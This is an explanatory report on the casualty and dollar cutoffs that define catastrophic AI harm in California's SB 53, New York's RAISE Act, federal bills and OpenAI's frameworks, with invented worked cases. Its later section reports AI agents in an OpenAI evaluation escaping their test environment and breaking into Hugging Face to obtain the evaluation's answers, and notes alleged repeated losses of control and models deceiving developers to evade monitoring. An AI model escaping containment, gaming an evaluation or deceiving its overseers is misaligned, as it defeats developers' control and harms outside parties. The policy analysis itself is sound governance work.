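# Severity cutoffs that define catastrophic AI harm and the serious harms just below them

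## What a severity cutoff is and what it decides

A severity cutoff is the amount of harm, counted in deaths, injuries or money, at which a law or a company starts to treat harm from artificial intelligence (AI) as catastrophic or severe. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, sets its cutoff at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses a much higher cutoff for its own safety work. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), "severe harm" means a disaster that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or one that does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

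If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's cutoff is about 40 times higher in people and 200 times higher in money than a cutoff of 50 people or $1 billion. Many harms could therefore pass the lower cutoff without reaching OpenAI's.

In an invented case, a developer finds that its new model, given a goal and left to run by itself, can break into the control systems of a regional power grid and shut the grid down. In the developer's scenario, the blackout lasts four days in winter, 80 people die or are seriously injured, and burst pipes, burnt-out transformers and spoiled stock add up to $2 billion in damage. This exceeds California's cutoffs for both casualties and damage. Reaching OpenAI's cutoff would take 25 times the casualties or 100 times the damage. Lost wages and sales would reduce the difference in damage somewhat,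 because OpenAI counts economic damage and not only damage to property.

### The laws and documents involved

California's legislature first tried to regulate these models in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers to build in a full shutdown capability and undergo yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes SB 53 as a pared-down successor. That bill became law on September 29, 2025, and mostly requires developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk of harm above its cutoff. New York's RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely, and the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same cutoff. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, whose definition Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier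 AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "virtually identical" to the other two. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on January 1, 2027.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill that has not passed, would set national rules for the same models. Its July 2026 text repeats the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. According to Targeted News Service, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, released a summary of an updated version on November 19, 2026, with the full text to follow, so details may change.

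The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act, including the duty to manage "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale harms from the most capable general-purpose models. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses and manages the gravest risks of its most capable models. Developers first wrote these frameworks voluntarily, but SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one.

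OpenAI publishes two such documents with different cutoffs. It wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations under SB 53 and the EU Code, and that document uses lower figures than the Preparedness Framework, 50 deaths and $1 billion. OpenAI acknowledges there that the Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk". The four-day blackout therefore meets the cutoff in the *Frontier Governance Framework* but not the one in the Preparedness Framework.

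### Capability thresholds

People often confuse a severity cutoff with a capability threshold, which is a level of model ability that triggers safeguards whether or not any harm has happened. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks if it can automate a complete operation against "reasonably hardened targets", or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful software vulnerabilities. The grid model probably qualifies, in which case OpenAI would require safeguards against misuse before release, even though no blackout has occurred. One way for a model to reach the higher Critical threshold is to be able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help. At that point OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

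OpenAI derives these thresholds from scenarios of severe harm, but they are only loosely tied to the severity cutoffs. The dollar cutoffs in OpenAI's two frameworks differ by a factor of about 200, yet the cyber thresholds are nearly word for word the same: High reappears in the Frontier Governance Framework as Tier 2, and Critical as Tier 3. On paper, there is little sign that the framework with the lower cutoff reacts to weaker hacking tools, although the severity figures alone would suggest that it does.

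In SB 53, the legislature set how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic, but each large developer chooses its own capability thresholds. The developer must publish how it defines those thresholds and how it uses them to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Two companies could therefore treat the grid model differently and both comply. One might add safeguards the first time the model breaks into a test network, while the other might wait until it can do so reliably.

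### Coverage thresholds

A coverage threshold is an amount of computing or revenue that determines which models and companies a law applies to. Under SB 53, a "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or begun to train such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same two figures.

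Whether SB 53 covers a model does not depend on how much damage the model can do. If the grid model took half that much computing power to train, the law would not apply to it, even though it could cause the same blackout. California's legislators acknowledged in the statute's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be necessary. A company with enough computing power but only $200 million in revenue would have to report certain incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but it would not have to publish a framework.

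Legislators have also made coverage thresholds easier to revise than severity cutoffs. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act bill would let a Commerce Department official raise the figures for computing power, revenue and AI spending by regulation, taking inflation into account, but not the $1 billion damage figure. In New York, the office that administers the RAISE Act can recommend changes to any part of the law in its annual reports, the first of which is due in 2028. In all three cases, only a legislature can change the cutoffs of 50 people and $1 billion, and until it does, inflation will slowly lower the real value of the dollar figure.

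### Tolerated probability

The laws mostly give no number for how likely a harm must be before someone has to act. SB 53 covers a "foreseeable and material" risk but attaches no percentage to either word. The FRONTIER Act bill would require safeguards good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both, but it sets no probability figure. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says the company will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", a judgment based on both scale and probability, and it also gives no percentage.

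Some arithmetic on the grid model shows why the distinction matters. Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, summed over the ways it can happen. Suppose the developer puts the chance of the regional blackout at 1 in 1,000 per year:

0.001 × $2 billion = $2 million a year.

Suppose the same model could much more easily knock out the substations of a single city, with few injuries, $900 million in property damage and a 1 in 10 chance per year:

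0.1 × $900 million = $90 million a year.

The attack on the city carries 45 times the expected harm, but it is the one that falls below California's cutoff. A cutoff sorts harms by size alone, so a developer that looked only at harms above it would spend its effort on the attack with less expected harm. OpenAI, however, wants a high bar so that the most severe risks get "attention commensurate with their magnitude". Very large harms are usually rare, so they are easy to neglect in favor of frequent smaller ones. Both concerns are reasonable. Comparing expected harm also doesn't account for the possibility that a society could recover from ten moderate disasters but not from one that is ten times as large.

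### Forecasts and counts

Most uses of a severity cutoff come before anyone has been harmed. SB 53 applies its cutoff to risk, so the grid model's developer has to judge before release whether a hypothetical blackout would injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The answer depends on the weather, how long repairs take and whether the hospitals' generators start. One careful analyst might forecast 30 casualties and another 80. When forecasts differ this much, the figure of 50 is only a rough indication of scale, and the choice of scenario may matter more than the exact number in the statute.

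A cutoff can be a description instead of a number. A June amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published covers AI that disrupts critical infrastructure when the disruption is "reasonably likely to result in a significant impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The regional blackout would presumably qualify, and perhaps the city one too, without anyone forecasting a casualty count. The drawback is that nobody knows in advance what "significant" means.

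Cutoffs apply to harm that has already happened mainly in incident reporting. SB 53 requires developers to tell the state about any "critical safety incident", and one kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. To apply this cutoff to a real blackout, someone would have to count the injured and price the damage. The law's other kinds of incident have a far lower bar. If a model escapes its developer's control and injures one person, the developer must report it. The developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, even if no one is injured, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

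### What depends on the cutoff

The cutoff in SB 53 limits what a developer has to study. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks, and its report on each new model must summarize its assessments of them. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. These documents must cover the regional blackout, but the developer can choose whether to include the attack on the city. To count as catastrophic, the harm must also come from a single incident and by one of a few listed routes. For a cyberattack, the model must act without meaningful human oversight, so the same $2 billion in damage would fall outside that route if a hacker used the grid model as an assistant and directed every step.

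Developers must report a harm above the cutoff within a set time. California gives them 15 days after they discover a critical safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours.

A severity cutoff affects lawsuits indirectly. Under the RAISE Act, the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Victims of a blackout cannot sue under the Act, however large their losses, but it leaves their rights under other laws unchanged. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, before the bill was amended it would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A severity cutoff would then have helped decide whether a company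 could put a model on the market at all.

The FRONTIER Act bill would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model that poses an "imminent" catastrophic risk. A developer that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a present or impending one, so the same cutoffs of 50 people and $1 billion apply. If the other conditions held, the Secretary could use this power to prevent the regional blackout but not the city one. Reporting under the bill would be much broader, because the theft of a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how it behaves) or a loss of control would count as an incident even if nobody were injured. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the result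 as a government that can "see a lot, but still only act on large events". The bill would also limit new state rules on catastrophic risk, so the same definition would help determine what states could still regulate.

A cutoff can also decide which capabilities a developer tests for. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that at least one plausible scenario in that area leads to severe harm. OpenAI would test the grid model's hacking skills even though a four-day blackout falls far short of its cutoff, because other cyberattacks might reach it. Testing therefore covers smaller harms that depend on the same skill as a larger one, but can leave out those that don't.

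Persuasion may be an example. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (April 2025) reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes the company's explanation that the framework is for risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". He found this unconvincing and pointed out that the first version of the framework had a Critical threshold for content that could persuade almost anyone to act. It is hard to tell how much severity influenced the decision, since a capability must also be measurable, enable something new, and threaten harm that is either immediate or cannot be remedied. OpenAI adds that its wider safety work addresses many harms below the cutoff. Harmful manipulation has since returned as a risk category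 in the Frontier Governance Framework, but OpenAI calls its approach there "exploratory" and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before it.

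## How California's test of 50 people or $1 billion works

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a harm above the cutoff of 50 people or $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three listed things. The law also has several exclusions, one of which is in a different section from the definition.

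The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added text to three state codes, and the definition appears in two of them. The main definition is in section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code, alongside the duties to publish and report. Section 1107 of the Labor Code repeats it for employees who warn about dangers. The one difference, in AGORA's copy of the law, is that the Labor Code version covers any "foundation model", with no minimum amount of computing power. An employee who handles these risks at a frontier developer can therefore be legally protected when warning about a smaller model, even though the company's framework doesn't have to cover that model.

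### Risk and contribution

SB 53 gives no percentage for a "foreseeable and material" risk, so developers have to decide what the words mean. "Foreseeable" presumably excludes harms that no competent developer could have anticipated, but "material" is harder to interpret. A developer that judges materiality by probability alone might dismiss the regional blackout in the grid example, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year, but might not if it also considers the 80 casualties and $2 billion in damage. There is some support for considering size, because legislators wrote in their findings that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

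A developer can contribute to the harm through its "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model, so it can create a catastrophic risk without releasing anything. "Storage" would cover keeping model weights on a poorly guarded server where a thief could copy them, and "use" covers a company's own experiments.

A developer can "materially contribute" to a harm without being its main cause. It could still meet the definition if cold weather and old transformers also contributed to the blackout. The Future of Privacy Forum contrasts this with the original version of New York's RAISE Act, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's actions to be a "substantial factor". SB 53 has neither requirement. It also doesn't define how much contribution is material, so it is unclear whether a model that saved a weapons maker one week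 in a year-long project would qualify.

### Counting people

The test's casualty threshold is 51 people, all of whom can be injured rather than killed. Summaries often get this wrong. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on the bill, gives the full definition correctly, but its opening synopsis mentions only "more than 50 deaths". Fortune (2026) used the same shorthand in a story about a watchdog's claim that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments. The Future of Privacy Forum wrote "50 or more", which is off by one. Leaving out injuries is the more serious mistake, since many disasters injure far more people than they kill.

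On the natural reading, deaths and serious injuries count toward the same total, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries are enough. An attack that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million in property does not qualify, because it meets neither threshold and the definition has no provision for combining them.

Legislators did not define "serious injury" in SB 53. Elsewhere in the act, they used "bodily injury" for some of the incidents that developers must report and "serious physical injury" for dangers that require a warning within 24 hours. A lawyer could argue that they left "bodily" and "physical" out of the main definition on purpose, so lasting psychological harm counts. The omission could just as easily be loose drafting. A clause near the end of the act requires it to be interpreted liberally to carry out its purposes, which slightly supports the broader reading.

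It is also hard to decide which indirect deaths count. If an attack closes a hospital's emergency room and patients die in ambulances on the way to the next one, the attack has plausibly contributed materially to their deaths. But if an attack delays cancer scans across a region for a month, statisticians might estimate 70 extra deaths over the next five years without being able to identify any of the victims. SB 53 has no time limit on deaths and no method for counting them, so a developer could defend either including those 70 deaths or leaving them out.

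### Counting money

People usually shorten the $1 billion part of the test to "property damage", as the law firm Goodwin (2025) does in its summary. The enacted phrase, "damage to, or loss of, property", is wider. For example, if a thief empties an account, the owner has lost property even though nothing was damaged.

SB 53 also defines property as "tangible or intangible". Tangible property, such as transformers, buildings and warehouse stock, is physical. Intangible property, such as bank balances, patents and cryptocurrency, has value but no physical form. Trade secrets are probably intangible property too, although the loss is difficult to price when a thief copies a secret and the owner still has it.

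Company shares are also intangible property, so without a further rule, a fall in share prices could meet the test. If a model leaked the customer records of a $100 billion company and its shares fell by 2%, shareholders would lose $2 billion on paper. Legislators ruled this out by excluding any fall in the value of equity from the property total. In AGORA's copy, this exclusion has its own section after the penalties, section 22757.16 of the Business and Professions Code, rather than being listed with the definition's other exclusions. It appears again as section 1107.2 of the Labor Code. Because the exclusion concerns lost value, it presumably wouldn't apply if an agent stole $1.2 billion worth of shares outright, since the owners would have lost the shares themselves.

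The largest open question about the $1 billion threshold is whether lost revenue counts. If an attack stops a shop from taking card payments for two days, the shop loses sales but still has everything it owned.

California courts have dealt with similar language in other fields, but two rulings support opposite answers on whether property damage includes economic loss. In its McMillin Albany opinion, posted on the California Courts website, the state Supreme Court wrote of building defects "resulting in both economic loss and property damage", which treats the two as different things. An appeal court went the other way in Thee Sombrero v. Scottsdale Insurance Company, according to the construction blog My Construction Expert. After a city revoked a nightclub's permit, the court decided that an insurance policy's coverage for property damage extended to the economic loss from no longer being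 able to use the building as a nightclub. Neither case interprets SB 53. The insurance ruling is probably the weaker guide, since it concerned a private policy's terms, and courts tend to resolve doubts about policies in favor of the policyholder.

The text of SB 53 leaves unclear whether lost revenue counts toward the $1 billion. Legislators wrote "property" rather than "economic damage", the phrase OpenAI chose for its Preparedness Framework, which suggests that they meant something narrower. But they also explicitly excluded a fall in share prices, which would have been unnecessary if only broken or stolen things counted. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described this exclusion as a recent amendment that "clarifies" the bill, which weakens the second argument, since legislators sometimes state the obvious to reassure people. On balance, lost revenue probably doesn't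 count, but a developer that relied on this would be taking a legal risk.

Some clean-up costs are easier to count as property damage than others. The price of new transformers should count because it is the ordinary way to measure damage to the old ones. It is less clear whether to count the bill from investigators who spend a month confirming that an attacker altered nothing, since the victim still has all its systems and data. If spending money were the same as losing property, almost any expense would qualify and the word "property" would limit very little.

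### One incident

All the harm counted toward the cutoff must arise from a single incident. The Assembly committee's analysis applies this rule to casualties as well as to money.

Legislators did not define "incident" in the phrase "single incident". The harm from one incident can clearly be spread across places and time. If someone releases a pathogen in one airport and people die in 30 countries over the next six months, all those deaths arise from one release. Incidents are harder to count when a model acts many times. A program that spreads by itself from one hospital to 400 others looks like one incident, because an unbroken chain of events links them all to a single start. If users give the same model 400 separate instructions and it breaks into 400 hospitals through 400 different flaws, it is hard to call that one incident without making the word "single" meaningless.

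Many realistic cases fall between these, such as one agent pursuing one goal against hundreds of victims, one after another. The state could cite the clause on liberal construction and argue that a coordinated campaign is one incident. A developer could answer that the word "single" must exclude something, and that if a shared cause were enough, everything a model ever did could count as one incident.

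### The three routes

Harm from a single incident counts only if the model is doing at least one of the following:

- providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in a way that is a cyberattack or would, if a human did it, be murder, assault, extortion or theft (including theft by false pretense, which means getting property by lying)
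- evading the control of its developer or user

The list of routes is closed, and a risk must involve one of them as well as meet the size test. Goodwin's summary introduces the routes with "such as", as if they were examples. The Future of Privacy Forum lists them as alternatives to the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds. If the routes were alternatives, a model that briefly escaped its developer's control would pose a catastrophic risk even if it could not hurt anyone.

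The routes treat human direction differently. A model's expert help with a weapons project counts even if a terrorist directs every step, but harm from a cyberattack or ordinary crime under the same degree of human direction does not count unless the model also evades control.

The list of crimes is short and leaves out manslaughter and arson. Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent set drug doses overnight with nobody checking, and the agent makes an error that kills 60 patients. A human who made the same error might be guilty of manslaughter, but not of murder, which requires malice. The 60 deaths would therefore not count unless the agent was also evading control. It's also unclear how to apply crimes that depend on intent to software. The practical approach is probably to ask what a human who showed the same pattern of conduct must have intended.

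The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained the routes in terms of marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already posed. An expert group convened by Governor Newsom had recommended that focus. According to the committee, each route used to require expert knowledge. A search engine can point to papers about deadly pathogens, for example, but a frontier model can combine them and guide a user through making a pathogen. This explains the weapons route well, but it fits the cyberattack route less well. A model that turns an unskilled person into a capable hacker also replaces expert knowledge, yet the definition excludes that person's attack if he supervises it. The committee also emphasized that models can now work with little or no human prompting, which may be why legislators excluded supervised attacks.

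### The other exclusions

Besides lost equity value, SB 53 excludes three kinds of risk. One is risk from information that a model outputs if the same information is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form". The public source can't be another foundation model, so a developer can't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's chatbot also gives it. The exclusion would cover a recipe copied from a textbook, but probably not a working protocol that the model assembled from 40 scattered papers, because nobody could have found it in that form. The exclusion covers only information, so it shouldn't apply when a model uses a published hacking technique to break into a network by itself.

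The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, but not that of state police or foreign armies. A lawful American military strike that relied on a frontier model would fall outside the definition regardless of how many people it killed.

The last exclusion covers harm from a model in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It mostly repeats the contribution requirement and is probably there to reassure developers whose model is a minor component of someone else's product, such as a model that only writes the summaries in a program that controls a chemical plant.

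### A break-in that was too small

The best-known test of the definition so far came in July 2026, when AI agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the evaluation's answers. No human appears to have told them to. The incident probably fits two of the definition's three routes, because the break-in looks like an autonomous cyberattack and the agents arguably also evaded OpenAI's control.

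The break-in fell far short of the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found "limited monetary harm and no physical injury". They also considered whether the break-in showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", a condition for one kind of incident that developers must report even if nobody is hurt. They thought this condition would be the hardest to meet because the event was so far from mass injury or destruction. That is debatable, because catastrophic risk concerns what a model could foreseeably do, and an unprompted attack on a real company may be good evidence of that even when the damage is small.

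State officials also concluded that the break-in did not have to be reported. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold," according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Later that month, OpenAI asked the state to toughen the law, which the company had originally opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

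The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Under SB 53's single-incident rule, the state cannot add up the harm from these small losses of control and count them as one catastrophe. The Attorney General sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which have no severity cutoff. Four advocacy groups also sued five AI companies under the unfair competition law that month, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

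### Five invented cases

The Hugging Face break-in probably met the rules on conduct but was too small to count. A harm well above 50 people or $1 billion can also fall outside the definition if it fails a requirement other than size. The term "sub-threshold harm" covers both this kind of harm and serious harms that are too small for a cutoff.

In each case below, the developer foresees the outcome as a realistic possibility for its frontier model, and the model's contribution is material.

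| Case | Above the numbers? | Single incident? | Listed route? | Catastrophic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent acting alone steals $1.2 billion from one exchange | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A human gang steals the same sum with a model's help | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| An autonomous attack on a hospital network seriously injures 60 people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 50,000 people lose $25,000 each to separate scams | Only if added together | No | If agents act alone | No |
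| An autonomous attack causes an outage that costs $3 billion in lost business and breaks nothing | Only if lost business counts | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

The lone agent's theft is the easy case. "Loss of" property is enough, even if nothing breaks and nobody is hurt, and cryptocurrency and customer balances are intangible property. The theft fits the route for autonomous crime because no human supervises the agent. Moving the money in 3,000 small transfers over a weekend shouldn't matter, since they are all parts of one theft from one victim.

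If a gang uses the model to steal the money, the exchange loses just as much, but the case depends on whether the model acted with "no meaningful human oversight." The route for evading control doesn't apply, even if the gang tricked the model into ignoring its developer's restrictions, because the definition requires the model to do the evading. Here people got around the restrictions, and the model did as they asked. The result could change if the gang supervised less. If they typed one instruction on Friday and came back on Monday to find the money, the state could reasonably argue that nobody had meaningfully overseen the model.

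This distinction also affects safeguards. Refusing suspicious requests and closing criminals' accounts would help against the gang, while containment and monitoring are needed for an agent acting alone. A developer that wrote its framework only around SB 53's definition could describe its containment in detail and say little about organized crime, even though the two thefts cost the same.

Whether the hospital case qualifies depends on the word "serious". Sixty serious injuries are enough even without deaths or property damage, so a reader who knew only the "50 deaths" shorthand would wrongly exclude this case. If doctors later decide that 12 of the injuries were minor, 48 serious injuries remain and the harm no longer qualifies. A developer forecasting the harm before release has even less information, because it must guess how many patients would be on ventilators or in surgery when the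 network failed.

The scams add up to $1.25 billion, and if AI agents run them unsupervised, each one is theft by false pretense. But the single-incident rule excludes them, because each scam takes only $25,000, far below the $1 billion cutoff. If an agent instead found one flaw in a bank's software and took $25,000 from each of 50,000 accounts in a single night, the number of victims and the total loss would be the same, but the theft would probably count because it looks like one incident. The state's best argument for including the scams would be that one agent had run all of them as a single campaign. That argument would fail if different criminals ran different copies of the model, and the criminals' supervision would probably exclude most of the scams anyway.

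The outage causes the largest loss of the five cases, and whether it meets the test is the least certain. Suppose the attack takes a payment network offline for three days, after which it returns with every record intact. If lost revenue isn't "damage to, or loss of, property", none of the $3 billion counts. A fall in the payment company's share price wouldn't count either, because of the equity exclusion. If shops and restaurants also had to throw away $300 million in spoiled food, that loss would count, but it would be $700 million short of the $1 billion threshold.

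## How legislators arrived at the numbers

California's legislators cut the casualty figure in SB 53 from more than 100 people to more than 50 in the summer of 2025, shortly before they passed the bill. New York, Illinois and the sponsors of two federal proposals have since adopted both that figure and California's $1 billion threshold. The federal proposals are the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and its successor, the FRONTIER Act bill.

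| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Money | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California), June 2024 version | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | Governor vetoed the bill |
| RAISE Act (New York), as first passed in 2025 | 100 | $1 billion | Legislature amended it in March 2026 |
| SB 53 (California), July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Legislature amended it by September |
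| SB 53, September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Became law |
| RAISE Act, March 2026 amendment | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois), 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Sponsors turned part of it into the FRONTIER Act bill |
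| FRONTIER Act bill, July 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | In committee |

The numbers have not changed since September 2025, but the wording around them has, and some of the wording changes matter more than the halving of the casualty figure.

### SB 1047 and "mass casualties"

SB 1047 used the term "critical harm" rather than catastrophic risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the June 2024 version, lists four kinds:

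- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model acting autonomously in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it
- other grave harms of comparable severity

"Mass casualties" had no numeric threshold, so a developer could not tell whether an attack that injured 60 people would qualify. For cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, harm from "multiple related incidents" could be counted together. The last item, which has no equivalent in SB 53, also let the state argue that a harm counted even if it matched none of the other items.

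This vagueness would have been costly for developers, because SB 1047 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. For a first violation, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor.

Governor Newsom does not seem to have vetoed the bill because of its severity cutoff. In the parts of his veto message that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later reproduced, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not object there to the $500 million or "mass casualties" cutoffs.

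### The move to 100 people and $1 billion

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in 2025. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), his February version was largely a whistleblower bill. He expanded it in July, after Governor Newsom's working group published its report on regulating frontier models. The new text covered the death or serious injury of more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Wiener called it "a working draft" and asked for feedback. New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act, which also used a threshold of 100 people, but its governor had not yet acted on it.

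Legislators doubled the dollar figure between SB 1047 and SB 53 and narrowed what counts toward it. SB 1047 counted "damage", a word broad enough to include lost business. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 counted "damage to rights in money or property". The enacted version counts "damage to, or loss of, property" and excludes any fall in the value of equity. An attack that took a payment network offline for three days and cost shops $3 billion in sales probably doesn't qualify under SB 53, though it would have had a fair chance under SB 1047 if payment networks are critical infrastructure.

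SB 53 leaves unclear whether lost revenue counts, and the removal of "rights in money" is only weak evidence that it doesn't. A developer's lawyer could argue that legislators deliberately removed those words to exclude purely financial losses. But the Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis uses the new phrase when it sets out the bill's definition and the old phrase when it explains that definition, as if the two meant the same thing.

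### What changed between July and September 2025

In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described that month's draft as covering harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The last two terms normally cover a series of related acts, such as a fraud with many victims. If one AI agent ran 50,000 scams that took $25,000 each, the state could have added up the losses to reach $1.25 billion. The enacted law kept only "single incident", which probably rules out combining losses this way.

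Legislators also narrowed the definition of how a model can cause the harm. The July draft covered cyberattacks that a model could "conduct or assist in", so a $1.2 billion theft by a gang that hacked an exchange with a model's help would have qualified. The enacted law requires the model to act with no meaningful human oversight. The July draft also covered any serious or violent felony that a model committed with "limited human intervention", along with extortion and theft. California's list of serious felonies includes arson, which the enacted law leaves out.

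Legislators also changed the rules on reporting smaller incidents. The July draft would have required developers to report any loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", with no minimum amount. By September, the wording covered only a loss of control that caused death or bodily injury. OpenAI would likely have had to report the Hugging Face break-in under the July wording, because it caused some monetary harm, but probably not under the September wording.

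In September, the Assembly committee attributed most of these changes to "opposition concerns" and listed how legislators had narrowed the bill. They had dropped a requirement for independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They had also added the exclusions for equity losses, public information and lawful federal activity. The committee didn't list the change from 100 people to 50, which brought more harms into the definition, while nearly every other change removed harms or duties.

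### The federal versions

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) uses California's two figures and its short list of crimes but leaves out three of California's limits. The harm does not have to arise from a single incident, the act does not exclude a fall in share prices, and the developer does not have to "materially contribute" to the harm. Instead, the deaths, injuries or damage must come about "as a result of" what the model does.

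Without the single-incident rule, the 50,000 scams could count again if the agent ran them unsupervised. The sponsors may have intended this, or they may just have shortened California's text. The wording that replaces "materially contribute" could narrow the definition in some cases, because a model can contribute to a disaster without the disaster being its result.

When Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later, they restored all three limits. The bill also adds a "cyber weapon" to California's list of weapons and replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available". The weapons provision does not require the model to act without human oversight, so it might cover an attack in which a gang directed every step. The bill does not define "cyber weapon". A program that shuts down power stations would presumably qualify, but it is less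 clear whether a tool for stealing passwords would.

The table below compares how four invented cases would probably fare under each version if the developer could foresee the harm and the model contributed materially to it.

| Case | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An autonomous attack seriously injures 60 hospital patients | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
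| One unsupervised agent runs 50,000 scams that take $25,000 each | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
| A gang uses a model to hack an exchange and steal $1.2 billion | Yes | No | No | Possibly |
| An agent leaks a company's records and its shares lose $2 billion in value | Possibly | No | Possibly | No |

Only the hospital case depends on the change from 100 people to 50. The other three depend on how the text treats related incidents, human direction and share prices. The last three versions have the same headline figures but lead to different results in three of the four cases.

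The FRONTIER Act's prospects are uncertain. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which received it on July 23. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Congress made no progress on binding rules that month and that Senate Republicans refused to speed up votes on two AI safety bills. Trahan's summary of an updated version in November suggests that the sponsors are still working on the FRONTIER Act.

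### Reasons on the record

The Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis comes closest to an official explanation of SB 53's definition. The committee first asks which risks are especially concerning and whether there is evidence that a large developer's model could cause them. It then quotes the governor's working group, which advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds to that of older technologies. The committee presents the whole definition, including the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, as a way of following that advice.

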